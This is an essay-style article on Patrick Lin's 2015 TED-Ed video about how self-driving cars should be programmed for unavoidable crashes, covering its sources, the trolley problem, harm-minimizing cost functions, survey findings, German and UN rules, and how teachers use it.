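# Patrick Lin's TED-Ed video "The ethical dilemma of self-driving cars" (2015)

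## The video, its author and the debate it came from

*The ethical dilemma of self-driving cars* is an animated lesson by the philosopher Patrick Lin, 4 minutes 16 seconds long. TED-Ed published it on 8 December 2015, according to *Patrick Lin speaks at Tech Museum on May 13*, Santa Clara University's notice for a later talk. Lin asks how makers should program a self-driving car to act in a crash it cannot avoid. He argues that a choice somebody writes into software months beforehand differs morally from a human driver's panicked swerve, even if the car moves in exactly the same way. Here, a self-driving car means one that drives without human control for long stretches. Engineers also call it an autonomous or automated vehicle.

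Addison Anderson narrated the lesson, Amy Adkins edited the script, and Yukai Du illustrated it, and animated it with Jiaqi Wang and Kevin O'Shea. lesterbanks' *The Ethical Dilemma of Self-driving Cars* (2015), a post on a computer-graphics blog, includes the full credits and a note from Du, who had made one TED-Ed lesson before.

TED-Ed is TED's youth and education initiative. Its lessons begin with a three- to five-minute animation, which an educator makes with a scriptwriter and an animator, followed by classroom material. KQED's *TED-Ed Lessons Bite-Sized and Delicious Learning Snacks*, whose writer had made a TED-Ed lesson, describes three parts of this material: "Think" sets questions on the video, "Dig Deeper" links to further material, and "Discuss" gives students a place to debate the video. Lin's lesson has links and a quiz, according to Lesson Planet's review for teachers, *The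 Ethical Dilemma of Self-Driving Cars*.

### Lin and the Cal Poly group

Lin is a professor of philosophy at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo. He directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group there, a non-partisan think tank on the risks, ethics and social effects of new technologies. Its members develop courses, publish reports, give public lectures and talk to policymakers, companies and the press. The group formed in 2007, after Lin came to Cal Poly, and first worked on nanotechnology, according to *Cal Poly professors lay the groundwork for emerging technology and sciences* in the student newspaper, Mustang News. It later turned to robots, and its reports include one, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, on autonomous military robots. Some of the vocabulary from that work carried over to cars. In the video, Lin likens crash software to a "targeting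 algorithm".

Lin spent the academic year 2013–14 on sabbatical at Stanford, where he gave ethics advice to Google, Tesla, Nissan, the Daimler and Benz Foundation and the insurer State Farm, among others, according to Cal Poly Magazine. In the abstract of a talk from the following year, *Ethics and Autonomous Cars*, he made the claim behind most of his writing about cars, that any design involving a trade-off, such as striking one object instead of another, requires a judgment about how much each is worth. Engineers can measure the speed of a car and the mass of an obstacle, but they cannot measure how much each object is worth.

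### The trolley problem

The philosophical side of the debate began with a paper on abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who cannot stop it but can choose between two tracks. The tram will kill five workmen on one track or a single workman on the other. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless he convicts somebody of a crime. The real culprit is unknown, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man. Although both choices would sacrifice one life to save five, most people think the driver should steer toward the one man but are repelled by the idea of the judge framing someone.

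Foot explains this by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to bring them aid. The driver has two conflicting negative duties, because he will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to aid five others, and the duty not to injure is normally stricter than the duty to aid.

Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle and then changed the case in a way that made Foot's answer harder to accept. In her version, set out in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the driver has fainted and a bystander is standing next to a switch. A bystander who throws the switch kills one person, while one who does nothing lets five die. Killing is roughly causing a death, and letting die is roughly failing to stop a death that something else is already causing. If killing one person were always worse than letting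 five die, the bystander would have to leave the switch alone. Thomson thought it was permissible for the bystander to throw the switch, but not for a surgeon to cut up one healthy patient to save five who need organs. The trolley problem in the strict sense is to explain why these cases differ when the numbers are the same. Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander, as Lillehammer records in a Cambridge collection of essays also called *The Trolley Problem*.

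Lillehammer also describes a looser use of the term. "Trolley problem" can mean a whole way of thinking about morality, through sketched cases in which a few people choose among a few actions with fixed outcomes. This use matters most for cars, because a dilemma about a car is usually a single forced choice rather than a pair of cases to reconcile, as Foot's and Thomson's were.

A self-driving car looks more like Foot's tram than Thomson's bystander, since the car does the hitting whichever way it goes. Lin's 2014 Wired article, *Here's a Terrible Idea*, brings back the bystander's choice. It opens with a driver who has aimed a car at five people. The car takes over the steering and swerves, killing one person who was standing out of the way. If the software had not intervened, its maker could have said that it only let five people die. By intervening, it killed someone, and Lin thought this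 difference could matter to a manufacturer worried about liability.

### Avoiding a crash and choosing one

In this literature, crash avoidance means braking or steering so that no collision happens. Crash optimization means choosing, when a collision is unavoidable, the one that will probably do the least harm, a rule called harm minimization. To implement it, a programmer writes a cost function that assigns an expected cost to each path open to the car, and the software selects the path with the lowest.

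A self-driving car needs the second kind of program because even a very good car cannot always stop in time. Goodall (2014) argued this from stopping times in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*. At 100 kilometers per hour, a passenger car takes three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer takes eight, and no system can reliably predict what everyone nearby will do for that long. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation in which every possible movement of the vehicle ends in a crash. Good software can make such states rarer, but it cannot rule them out on a road shared with pedestrians, deer and human drivers. Handing control back to the person in the driver's seat doesn't help much either. Lin cited simulator research in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the situation, while a typical accident allows only one or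 two.

Cars are also unusual because they can predict several different crashes and steer toward one of them. In a companion paper, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall compared them with aircraft, for which every collision is a catastrophe, and with vehicles on guided tracks, which can avoid a collision in only one dimension.

### Where the script came from

Little in the video was new in December 2015. Lin had been publishing its parts for more than two years.

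The earliest piece is *The Ethics Of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think*, which Wired published on 30 July 2013. In it, Lin considered the argument that self-driving cars are an ethical gain if they save lives overall, 16,000 a year in his example, even if some people die who would otherwise have lived. This argument is consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions only by their results, and Lin doubted that the net number of lives saved settled the matter. The video's phrase "morally murky decisions" echoes the article's title.

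Lin's *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, published in The Atlantic in October 2013, contains the central idea of the later script. Lin wrote that people may forgive a human driver for a bad split-second decision, but that programmers "don't have that luxury", because they have time to get it right and so bear more responsibility. He explained the trolley problem at some length, including the variant in which a bystander must push a very large man onto the tracks to stop the train. He also answered the objection that such cases are too unlikely to discuss.

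The video's two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without, had appeared in Wired in May 2014, in "The Robot Car of Tomorrow May Just Be Programmed to Hit You". That article began with a choice between hitting a Volvo SUV and a Mini Cooper, a passage Payne (2014) quoted in *Autonomous vehicles* on the robotics site Robohub. The article also made the targeting claim, according to Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014). The poll put Lin's dilemmas to readers, and its main finding was that they preferred random chance to an informed decision. Random choice is also one of the video's open questions.

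Goodall had used the example of the motorcyclists in 2014 to argue against a program that minimizes the cost of damage. Such a program would steer toward the rider with the helmet, who is less likely to suffer an expensive brain injury. Lin cited Goodall for the example, and Goodall in turn drew on Lin's articles of 2013, so the case is better seen as the shared work of a small group of writers than as one author's invention.

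Lin gathered all of this in "Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars", an open-access chapter in the Springer volume *Autonomous Driving*. The volume has a 2016 copyright date, but Lin last consulted his web references in July 2014, well over a year before the video came out. He cut much of the chapter's material for the video.

The chapter opens with a car that will kill both an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old grandmother unless it swerves into one of them. Lin grants that many people would spare the girl, but notes that the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body with more than 430,000 members, forbids discrimination by age. The video leaves out this example and builds its dilemmas around vehicles and helmets. The closest it comes to the girl and the grandmother is a question about cars that consider details of their passengers'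 lives.

The video also leaves out the school bus case, in which a car on a cliff road meets a bus that is partly in its lane and carries 28 children and a driver. With the car's occupant, 30 people are at risk. If the car hits the bus and each person has a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is ten. If the car drives off the cliff, only its occupant dies, but that death is certain. A consequentialist program would therefore drive off the cliff whenever the average risk of death in a collision is above one in thirty. Lin worried less about the arithmetic than about consent, since the owner may never have learned that the car could make this sacrifice. The video's opening scene keeps the possibility that the passenger dies to spare others but omits the calculation.

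Lin left the trolley problem, which has its own section in the chapter, out of the video and doesn't mention it by name. He also left out a case in which a car waiting for children to cross dodges a truck that is about to hit it from behind, which clears the truck's path to the children. The distinction between killing and letting die was dropped along with the trolley problem, but Lin kept the contrast between reacting and deciding in advance.

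### Self-driving cars in 2015

The description Lin posted with the video at Stanford begins, "Self-driving cars are already cruising the streets today." This was true of test cars. In a July 2013 Wired article, Lin had described riding in a Google car that prompted its human driver to take back the wheel because that model could not merge lanes, and he wrote that no car was "truly autonomous yet". Google's cars had covered more than 750,000 miles (about 1.2 million kilometers) in California by November 2014, according to Robohub's *Your car may be programmed to kill you* (2014). Goodall had calculated that an automated car would have to travel 482 million kilometers, roughly four hundred times as far, without a fatal crash before anyone could say with 99 percent confidence that it was safer than a human driver.

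Public debate about self-driving cars was ahead of the technology. Six months before the video, Techdirt's *Should Your Self-Driving Car Be Programmed To Kill You* (2015) discussed whether a car should sacrifice its passenger and noted that Google and its rivals had not yet debated the question in public. The crash that made news in February 2016 involved a misjudgment of another driver, not a choice among victims. A Google car moving at 2 miles per hour pulled out in front of a city bus in Mountain View, California. Slate reported that nobody was hurt and that Google accepted fault. According to Hackaday's *The Predictability Problem with Self-Driving Cars* (2016), which attributed all earlier accidents with self-driving cars to other drivers, the test driver had expected the bus to slow down or stop, and the software had apparently predicted the same.

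### The video in outline

The script, which the language-learning site VoiceTube carries in full, opens with a self-driving car boxed in on all sides on a highway. A heavy object falls off the truck in front, and the car cannot stop in time. It can go straight into the object, left into an SUV with a high safety rating, or right into a motorcycle. Lin says a human driver's move would be a reaction, but the same move ordered in advance by a programmer "looks more like premeditated homicide". He concedes that self-driving cars should greatly reduce accidents and deaths, then applies the rule "minimize harm" to a second scene with two motorcyclists. In both scenes, he argues, the car's design amounts to a targeting algorithm.

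Lin then asks several questions and leaves them open. Would you buy a car that always saves as many lives as possible, or one that saves you at any cost? What if cars start to weigh the details of their passengers' lives? Could a random decision be better than a planned one? Should programmers, companies or governments decide? He ends by briefly defending thought experiments as a way to test moral intuitions.

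## The argument, premise by premise

Lin's script, in the transcript on VoiceTube, moves quickly from scene to scene and never sets out its argument in steps. Four claims carry it:

1. Self-driving cars will get into some crashes that they cannot avoid.
2. A driver who swerves is only reacting, but a programmer who orders the same swerve in advance has made a decision, and that "looks more like premeditated homicide".
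3. "Minimize harm", the obvious rule for making the decision, gives doubtful verdicts.
4. Any fixed preference about what to hit works as a targeting algorithm and burdens people who did nothing wrong.

Lin concludes that people should examine these choices before they arise on the road. This conclusion is modest, and weaker versions of the four claims would be enough to support it.

### Unavoidable crashes

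The claim about unavoidable crashes is the hardest of the four to dispute. Besides the argument from stopping times, Goodall gives the example of a car waiting at a traffic light, surrounded by other vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with complete information about its situation, the car might be unable to get out of the way.

Getting rid of human drivers would not solve the problem either. Goodall cites figures showing that in 2000 the United States had 256,000 crashes involving wildlife, 73,000 involving pedestrians and 51,000 involving cyclists. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) compares leaving out a crash program to leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic because the ship was "unsinkable".

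An unavoidable crash poses the moral dilemma in Lin's argument only when the car has more than one option and the choice affects who is at risk, two conditions that Nyholm states explicitly. The car at the traffic light faces no such dilemma because it can do little except reduce the impact. Critics doubt that these dilemmas happen often enough to matter. But software does something in every situation, including those its programmers never considered, so a company that writes no crash rule still determines what its cars will do.

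### Reaction and premeditation

In the boxed-in case, the car has three options, and each serves a different value. Swerving right into the motorcycle puts the passenger's safety first. Going straight into the fallen object minimizes the danger to everyone else but might kill the passenger. Lin calls swerving left into the SUV the middle ground, because an SUV with a high safety rating protects the people inside it fairly well.

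Lin makes two points by comparing a programmed swerve with homicide. The much better one, which he had already made in The Atlantic, is that the programmer has time to think and so loses the driver's excuse. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by Germany's transport minister, drew a similar contrast. It said that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. Courts judge culpability afterwards, considering the special circumstances, and a programmer cannot readily turn that judgment into a general rule beforehand.

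The weaker point is about intent. Someone who commits premeditated homicide, in the ordinary sense, wants a person dead or needs the death for some further purpose. A programmer who tells a car to take the least harmful path in an unavoidable crash wants nobody dead and hopes the instruction never runs. The programmer doesn't know who the victim will be, but that isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, since a person who leaves a bomb in a market doesn't know either. The bomber's plan fails if nobody dies, whereas the programmer would be glad if everyone survived.

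The German commission offered a better defense of general rules. It thought that programming cars to minimize the number of victims could be justifiable if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. Such a rule would have been in the eventual victim's interest too, until the victim became identifiable. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people who can't be identified in advance. A murderer's plan offers the victim no such benefit, so a rule that meets the commission's condition doesn't show an intent to kill, and Lin's comparison fails on this point.

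That condition is hard to meet, however, because a rule that always chooses to hit the SUV makes motorcyclists safer and SUV passengers less safe. It doesn't serve the interests of someone who always travels by SUV, though her complaint would be about fairness rather than homicide. The commission also refused to infer from its own argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. Its members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save.

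Lin's Springer chapter is more careful here than the video, which mentions only homicide. The chapter discusses a car that dodges a truck and so clears the truck's path to a group of children. Lin says one could construe this result as premeditated homicide if the programmer designed it deliberately, or as gross negligence if the programmer never saw the possibility.

Even the chapter's split leaves out the most likely person, a careful programmer who knows that somebody may die under any rule and picks the rule that makes deaths least likely. The commission compared this case to an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimize such risks. The analogy is helpful but imperfect, because an airbag mainly endangers the people it protects, while a swerve can move the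 danger to somebody else.

### Minimizing harm

Goodall wrote down a simple cost function for a harm-minimizing car. It gives each path X a score by adding up the possible outcomes x:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

P(x | X) is the probability of outcome x if the car takes path X, and s(x) is the severity of that outcome. Estimating the probabilities is a hard technical problem. Goodall thought the severity function was the hardest part morally, because it has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale.

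In the scene with the two motorcyclists, the rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so her path gets the lower score and the car hits her. Goodall, who used the case in a paper that Lin reviewed in draft, objected that under this rule the car hits people who paid for safety instead of people who did not.

The problem isn't limited to helmets. Goodall quotes the safety researcher Leonard Evans, who says that in the same crash, a woman is 28 percent more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A harm-minimizing car with cameras good enough to detect these differences would therefore steer toward sober young men.

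Lin objects to both answers in the helmet case. Hitting the rider who wears a helmet penalizes her for being responsible. Hitting the rider without one because he was irresponsible abandons harm minimization, and the car is then "meting out street justice". Only the first objection counts against minimizing harm, and it assumes that a rule can be unfair even when it saves the most lives, which a strict consequentialist would deny.

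The chapter contains an argument that a consequentialist could not dismiss so easily. If cars are programmed to hit helmeted riders rather than unhelmeted ones, some riders may stop wearing helmets, and some drivers may stop buying Volvos for the same reason. The rule could then increase the harm it is meant to reduce. Unfortunately, the video leaves this argument out.

Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive argument. Suppose cars face ten forced choices a year between hitting a helmeted rider and an unhelmeted one, and that hitting the helmeted rider saves 0.2 lives per choice. The rule then saves two lives a year. Suppose also that riding without a helmet adds three deaths per 10,000 riders a year. If about 6,700 riders (2 ÷ 0.0003) gave up their helmets, the extra deaths would cancel the gain.

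A car that minimizes harm in each crash can therefore cause more harm overall. The mistake was to judge each crash separately instead of the policy as a whole. Someone who counts the side effects can reject the rule and still be minimizing harm, so this result doesn't refute harm minimization. Lin's objection about fairness is separate, and would stand even if every rider kept wearing a helmet.

Riders would have little reason to give up their helmets. Suppose there are a million helmeted riders, and each of the ten forced choices a year kills one of them. The rule then exposes each rider to a risk of one in 100,000 a year, while the helmet removes a risk of 30 in 100,000. Taking off the helmet wouldn't make sense until there were about 300 forced choices a year. Still, people don't always work out the odds, and 6,700 riders are less than 1 percent of a million, so a few frightening news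 stories might be enough to persuade that many. The incentive argument depends on riders overreacting to a rare danger, which is possible, but Lin doesn't show that they would.

### Targeting

Lin says that in both scenes the car's design is "functioning as a targeting algorithm of sorts", because it systematically favors or discriminates against one type of object. In the chapter he shows that this is true of cars with opposite priorities. A car that puts its own passengers first should prefer to hit something light, such as a Mini Cooper or a motorcycle, while one that puts other people first should prefer to hit a Volvo SUV. The Volvo's owner then bears the burden only because they care about safety or have a large family to transport.

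"Targeting" is a loaded word. It suggests a weapon's program, which looks for something to hit. A crash program looks for a way to hit nothing, then ranks whatever paths are left. In his chapter, Lin claims only a loose relation to the military sense. The remaining point is that harm once distributed haphazardly would now fall on the same kind of person every time.

That is a real change, but it doesn't show that a fixed preference is wrong. A car that always brakes in its lane also has predictable victims, the people in front of it, and most people hurt in ordinary crashes did nothing wrong either. But a rule that picks its victims by a trait needs a special defense, especially if the trait is as admirable as wearing a helmet.

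Some fixed preferences may have such a defense. Lin suggests in the chapter that people who take self-driving cars onto public roads introduce the risk, so they may have a duty to bear most of the harm when the alternative is harming a pedestrian or a cyclist. Similarly, under one of the commission's rules, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, ran the Robohub poll on the helmet case in July 2014. Its write-up, *Results*, also covers a choice between an SUV and a compact car.

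| What should the car do? | Helmet or no helmet | SUV or compact car |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and leave the rest to chance | 45% | 37% |
| Pick by random number | 3% | not reported |
| Be unable to detect the difference | 30% | 25% |
| Hit the better-protected party | 2% | 20% |
| Hit the less-protected party | 10% | 3% |

The answers in the helmet case add up to only 90 percent, and the write-up doesn't give the number of respondents. The respondents were readers of a robotics site who chose to take part, so the figures don't show what the public thought.

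When asked for a general rule, 52 percent of respondents wanted to minimize overall harm to pedestrians and passengers by spreading it out, yet only 2 percent would hit the helmeted rider. That fits Lin's suggestion that people like the principle until they see its consequences. Most also opposed street justice, with 70 percent saying a car should not always choose to hit people who break traffic laws. Open Roboethics initiative suggested that the SUV was a more acceptable target because neither driver in that case is doing anything wrong, whereas the helmeted rider has the moral high ground over the rider without a helmet.

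Making the car ignore helmets may be harder than it sounds. Lin, quoted in the write-up, warned that a maker could be liable if its car had information that would have saved a life and failed to use it. To avoid that liability, the maker might have to prevent the car from collecting the information at all.

Lin's conclusion holds despite these objections because it depends only on the claims that crash software distributes risk among people, that its makers have time to think about how it should do so, and that reasonable people disagree about the answer. It would hold even if no one were a murderer and some preferences were just.

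### Which car would you buy?

Lin asks whether you would buy the car that saves the most lives or the one that saves you. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had just finished asking Americans almost the same question. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with 182 to 451 participants in each. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and received 25 cents.

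In one survey, 76 percent said it was more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 percent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. Participants in a third survey imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimized casualties.

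Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People think everyone would be better off if all cars minimized casualties, but each of them would rather ride in a car that puts its owner first. A law could require all cars to minimize casualties, but participants disliked that idea. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. If people behaved this way, the law might keep a safer technology off the road and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

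The survey responses were about cars that nobody could yet buy, in scenarios where the outcomes were certain, and the researchers warned that attitudes could change. Nyholm adds that such surveys collect preferences without asking for reasons. Nobody could seriously argue that other people's cars should minimize harm while one's own protects its owner.

But something similar did happen outside the surveys in 2016, when a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. After an outcry, he said that his remarks had been taken out of context. Nyholm suspects that the people who objected were not planning to buy a Mercedes.

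### Personal details and random choice

Lin also asks what happens if cars start to consider the details of their passengers' lives. The commission said that in an unavoidable accident, any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution is "strictly prohibited". Given Evans's figures, this rule requires cars to ignore facts they could use to reduce the expected number of deaths.

Random choice has a similar drawback. In the invented helmet example, a car that tossed a coin would cause one more death a year than a car that always hit the helmeted rider, but it would not always hit the same group of riders. In his chapter, Lin is uneasy about this solution because it means choosing between lives without deliberation when there may be reasons to prefer one outcome. In the helmet case, those reasons hardly seem good enough to make a coin toss worse.

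### Who should decide?

Lin's last question in the video is who should decide ("Programmers? Companies? Governments?"), and he leaves out the car's owner. Nyholm reviews several proposals to let owners choose, including an "ethical knob" that the car's user could set. Others reply that everyone would be safer if all cars had the same settings. Lin rejected the idea of owner choice in 2014, partly because some people might choose settings that reflect racist views. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which rules limit the available settings, but owners may choose more altruistic ones within those limits.

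A German government commission took up the question. Its fourteen members included a former constitutional judge as chair, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Under its rules, makers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise, and accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission said that a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. The heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies" appears in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge.

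Parts of this became law. The government's bill, in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires self-driving cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The act dates from 12 July 2021, according to a later Bundestag document.

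These clauses would not settle either of Lin's cases. All three options in the boxed-in case may endanger somebody's life, so giving priority to human life doesn't determine which to choose. In the helmet case, the answer depends on whether a helmet counts as a personal characteristic, which is unclear from the clause.

The newest official rules date from 24 June 2026, when a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Makers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring and reporting on how the cars perform on the road.

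The drafters chose to rely more on this evidence from makers than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Companies therefore make many of the decisions, and governments check their work. The competent human driver is also a lower minimum standard than Lin had in mind. He thought programmers, with months to consider a crash, owed the public better decisions than a driver could make in a second.

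## Who has watched it and how teachers use it

The video has had more than 2 million views, according to Net Literacy, a nonprofit that lists teaching resources on AI. Its listing doesn't give a date or name the platform. Clip Africa, a site that collects online videos, shows "2M plays" and describes the video as eight years old, so that count dates from about 2024. Neither figure comes directly from YouTube or TED, and both are round numbers, so the current total is uncertain.

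Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the survey about which car people would buy, also gave a TEDxCambridge talk on the subject, *What moral decisions should driverless cars make?* An undated copy of TED's data shows 1,147,381 views for the talk, a little over half of Lin's figure. The two counts may come from different dates and platforms, so the ratio is only rough. Rahwan's talk is also longer, at 13 minutes 11 seconds. If every viewer had watched to the end, 2 million views of Lin's video would total about 142,000 hours, and the views of Rahwan's talk about 252,000.

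Many viewers leave before the end, and a view count doesn't show how many. It can also undercount viewers, since a teacher who plays the video to 25 students adds one view. If 1 percent of the 2 million views were classes of that size, they would account for another 480,000 viewers. Copies on other sites add viewers that the YouTube total may not include. The University of Illinois has the video in its media library, for example, and the copy on VoiceTube has its own count of 24,842.

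### Subtitles

Volunteers have translated the lesson through Amara, a subtitling platform that TED uses. Nandor Debreceni edited the Swedish subtitles and Karl Hein the Estonian ones.

The Japanese subtitles on VoiceTube change Lin's argument in two places. They describe the rider with the helmet as someone who follows the rules and the rider without one as someone who breaks them, whereas Lin calls them only responsible and irresponsible. Lin also asks whether a random decision might be better than a planned one, but the subtitles replace the random decision with a split-second judgment. A student who relies on them will therefore compare reflexes with planning, which Lin does earlier in the video, and may never consider letting the car choose at random.

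### What teachers ask students to do

Oxford University Press uses the video in an online exercise on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Students say what concerns a utilitarian would have about self-driving cars and which utilitarian principles apply.

A student who simply repeats the helmet case has not answered the question, because a strict utilitarian cares about unfairness to the responsible rider only if it leaves people worse off. The student could give a better answer by starting with the deaths that self-driving cars are expected to prevent, which Lin mentions briefly, and then asking whether a rule for crashes could discourage people from buying the cars.

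A handout for a philosophy class, University of Colorado's *The Ethics of Driverless Cars*, links to Lin's video first in a list of talks and news reports. Its author then invents a case called "Trolley Revised", in which five people run in front of a driverless car that can avoid them only by hitting one pedestrian. Students look for a simple rule the car could follow, and the handout has a difficulty ready for each candidate:

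| Rule for the car | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Never harm a human being | The car will harm someone whatever it does |
| Do as little harm as possible | It hits the motorcyclist with the helmet, and might spare a famous surgeon over somebody else |
| Minimize harm, but adjust for who is breaking the law | It can't tell a confused driver on a one-way street from a malicious one |
| Avoid the worst kind of harm | It might paralyze 100 children to avoid killing one pedestrian |
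| Always protect the passengers | It pushes a bus full of children off a cliff |
| Let the owner choose | Everyone will probably choose to protect themselves |

This is good training in a basic method of moral philosophy, stating a principle and then looking for a case where it gives the wrong answer. The handout also goes further than the video in places. For the last rule, it suggests a legal "moral floor", much like Nyholm's compromise on owner settings, and lets students decide how high the floor should be. But the outcomes in these cases are nearly all certain, so students don't have to estimate how likely anyone is to die.

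*The Ethics of Self-driving Cars 1*, by Talukdar, is a 45-minute lesson plan for middle school, high school and beyond from PLATO, an organization that promotes philosophy in schools. Three of its six questions cover the options in the boxed-in case one at a time, and a fourth is about what the car should do. The last two are about how a reaction differs from a deliberate decision, and whether programming a car for an emergency can validly be called premeditated homicide. This last question is the best because it lets students challenge the video's most striking phrase. Talukdar leaves out the helmet case, so a class that follows the plan closely may never discuss what is wrong with minimizing harm.

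The most recent and fullest use is in University of Waterloo's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a set of slides on computing and society. Students first list what a car must sense and learn what cameras, radar and lidar do (lidar maps the surroundings with laser light). They also learn the six levels of driving automation, from none at level 0 to a car that can drive anywhere without help at level 5. They then watch Lin's video and Rahwan's talk and discuss five questions. One is directly about Lin's contrast and asks whether reactions differ from decisions when the outcome is the same. The others go beyond the video, including whether self-driving cars should behave as human drivers do or as human drivers should, and whether it is ethical to put the cars on public roads before anyone can guarantee that they are completely safe.

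The Waterloo students also make a short video about how self-driving cars could help or harm one group, such as truckers or people with disabilities. They then try the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a car should hit, and write 500 to 700 words about their choices and how useful the site is.

A listing in a resource library is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that many teachers have used the lesson. California Educators Together, a library for the state's teachers, includes TED-Ed's description of the lesson but no task for students. Lesson Planet suggests that students watch the video, follow its links and take the quiz at home, then discuss it in class. Its reviewer says the video "merely introduces" some of the dilemmas and recommends further research. Lesson Planet's counters show 34 views and 16 downloads.

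### Where the word "trolley" comes from

Lin never says "trolley" in the video. He begins with "This is a thought experiment" and immediately describes the highway scenario. When a class calls his case a trolley problem, the label comes from the teacher, a student or other material.

"Trolley Revised" in the Colorado handout also changes the case. It brings back the trolley problem's choice between five lives and one, which none of Lin's scenes includes. Students who start there therefore spend more time on how many people the car will hit than on who chose the target in advance.

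Students in other courses may learn the term "trolley problem" from other sources. Rahwan uses it in his talk, so students at Waterloo may learn it there. In *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy*, Wilk (2019) recommends teaching the trolley problem alongside the Moral Machine, and includes Lin's example of the girl and the grandmother from the Springer chapter. An AI ethics course from the Data Responsibly project begins with a 15-minute session titled *The Trolley Problem*. Students watch TED-Ed's separate lesson on the subject, by Eleanor Nelsen, and then discuss which other technologies might raise dilemmas like those of self-driving cars.

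City Tech OpenLab's *The Modern Trolley Problem*, on a course site at the City University of New York, may include Lin's video. It has two videos about the original trolley problem followed by one about self-driving cars. The site's title, "The Ethical Dilemma Behind Self-Driving Cars", is close to Lin's, but the site doesn't name the third video.

### Why it suits a class, and what a teacher must add

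The video takes up less than a tenth of a 45-minute lesson. Students need no knowledge of engineering or philosophy to follow it, and VoiceTube rates its English as intermediate. Lin gives no verdict, so students can't complete the exercise just by agreeing with him.

The video's open ending may frustrate some students. *Introducing Ethical Thinking about Autonomous Vehicles into an AI Course*, a separate two-and-a-half-hour activity from Model AI Assignments, warns of the same problem because it has no definite solution either. It advises teachers to tell students that the aim is to practice recognizing and working through moral problems. Lin's video is also less neutral than its ending suggests. Students hear the words "homicide", "street justice" and "targeting" before he asks his questions, and a teacher should ask whether each one is fair.

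The video's biggest gap is its treatment of probability. In the boxed-in case, going straight may mean "sacrificing your life", but a real car would only have an estimate of that risk. Students can see the difference with invented numbers. Suppose the car has a 6 percent chance of killing its passenger if it brakes hard and hits the object. Swerving into the SUV carries a 2 percent risk of death for the passenger and 1 percent for each of the SUV's two occupants. The expected number of deaths is 0.06 if the car goes straight and 0.04 if it hits the SUV, so swerving minimizes harm. If the risk to each SUV occupant is really 3 percent, the second figure rises to 0.08 and going straight is better, so the car would have to tell 1 percent from 3 percent in a fraction of a second.

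Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because the car has so little information and because of how tires grip the road. Braking and turning share a tire's limited grip. In the simplest textbook model, a car that uses 60 percent of its grip to turn has 80 percent left for braking. Goodall's figure of three seconds to stop from 100 kilometers per hour implies a distance of about 42 meters. With 80 percent of the braking force, that becomes 52 meters. A car that swerves and still hits something therefore hits it at a higher speed.

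Lin's scene doesn't explain why the car was so close to the truck. By the same figures, a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour two seconds behind the truck has a gap of about 56 meters. If it starts braking within half a second, it can stop in time even if the object doesn't slide forward after landing. The moral choice is then the much more ordinary one of how far back to follow, made before anything falls. A longer gap makes the passenger safer but slows the journey and makes it easier for other drivers to cut in.

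Santa Clara University's *The Ethics of Driverless Cars* (2017) announced a talk by Lin about crashes and everyday decisions that create or transfer risk, including how a car chooses its route. For instance, a car that avoids a busy highway by driving past a school moves risk from its passengers to children. For more recent material, a teacher could use *Goodness behind a wheel*, a 2026 study of moral judgment in realistic traffic simulations.

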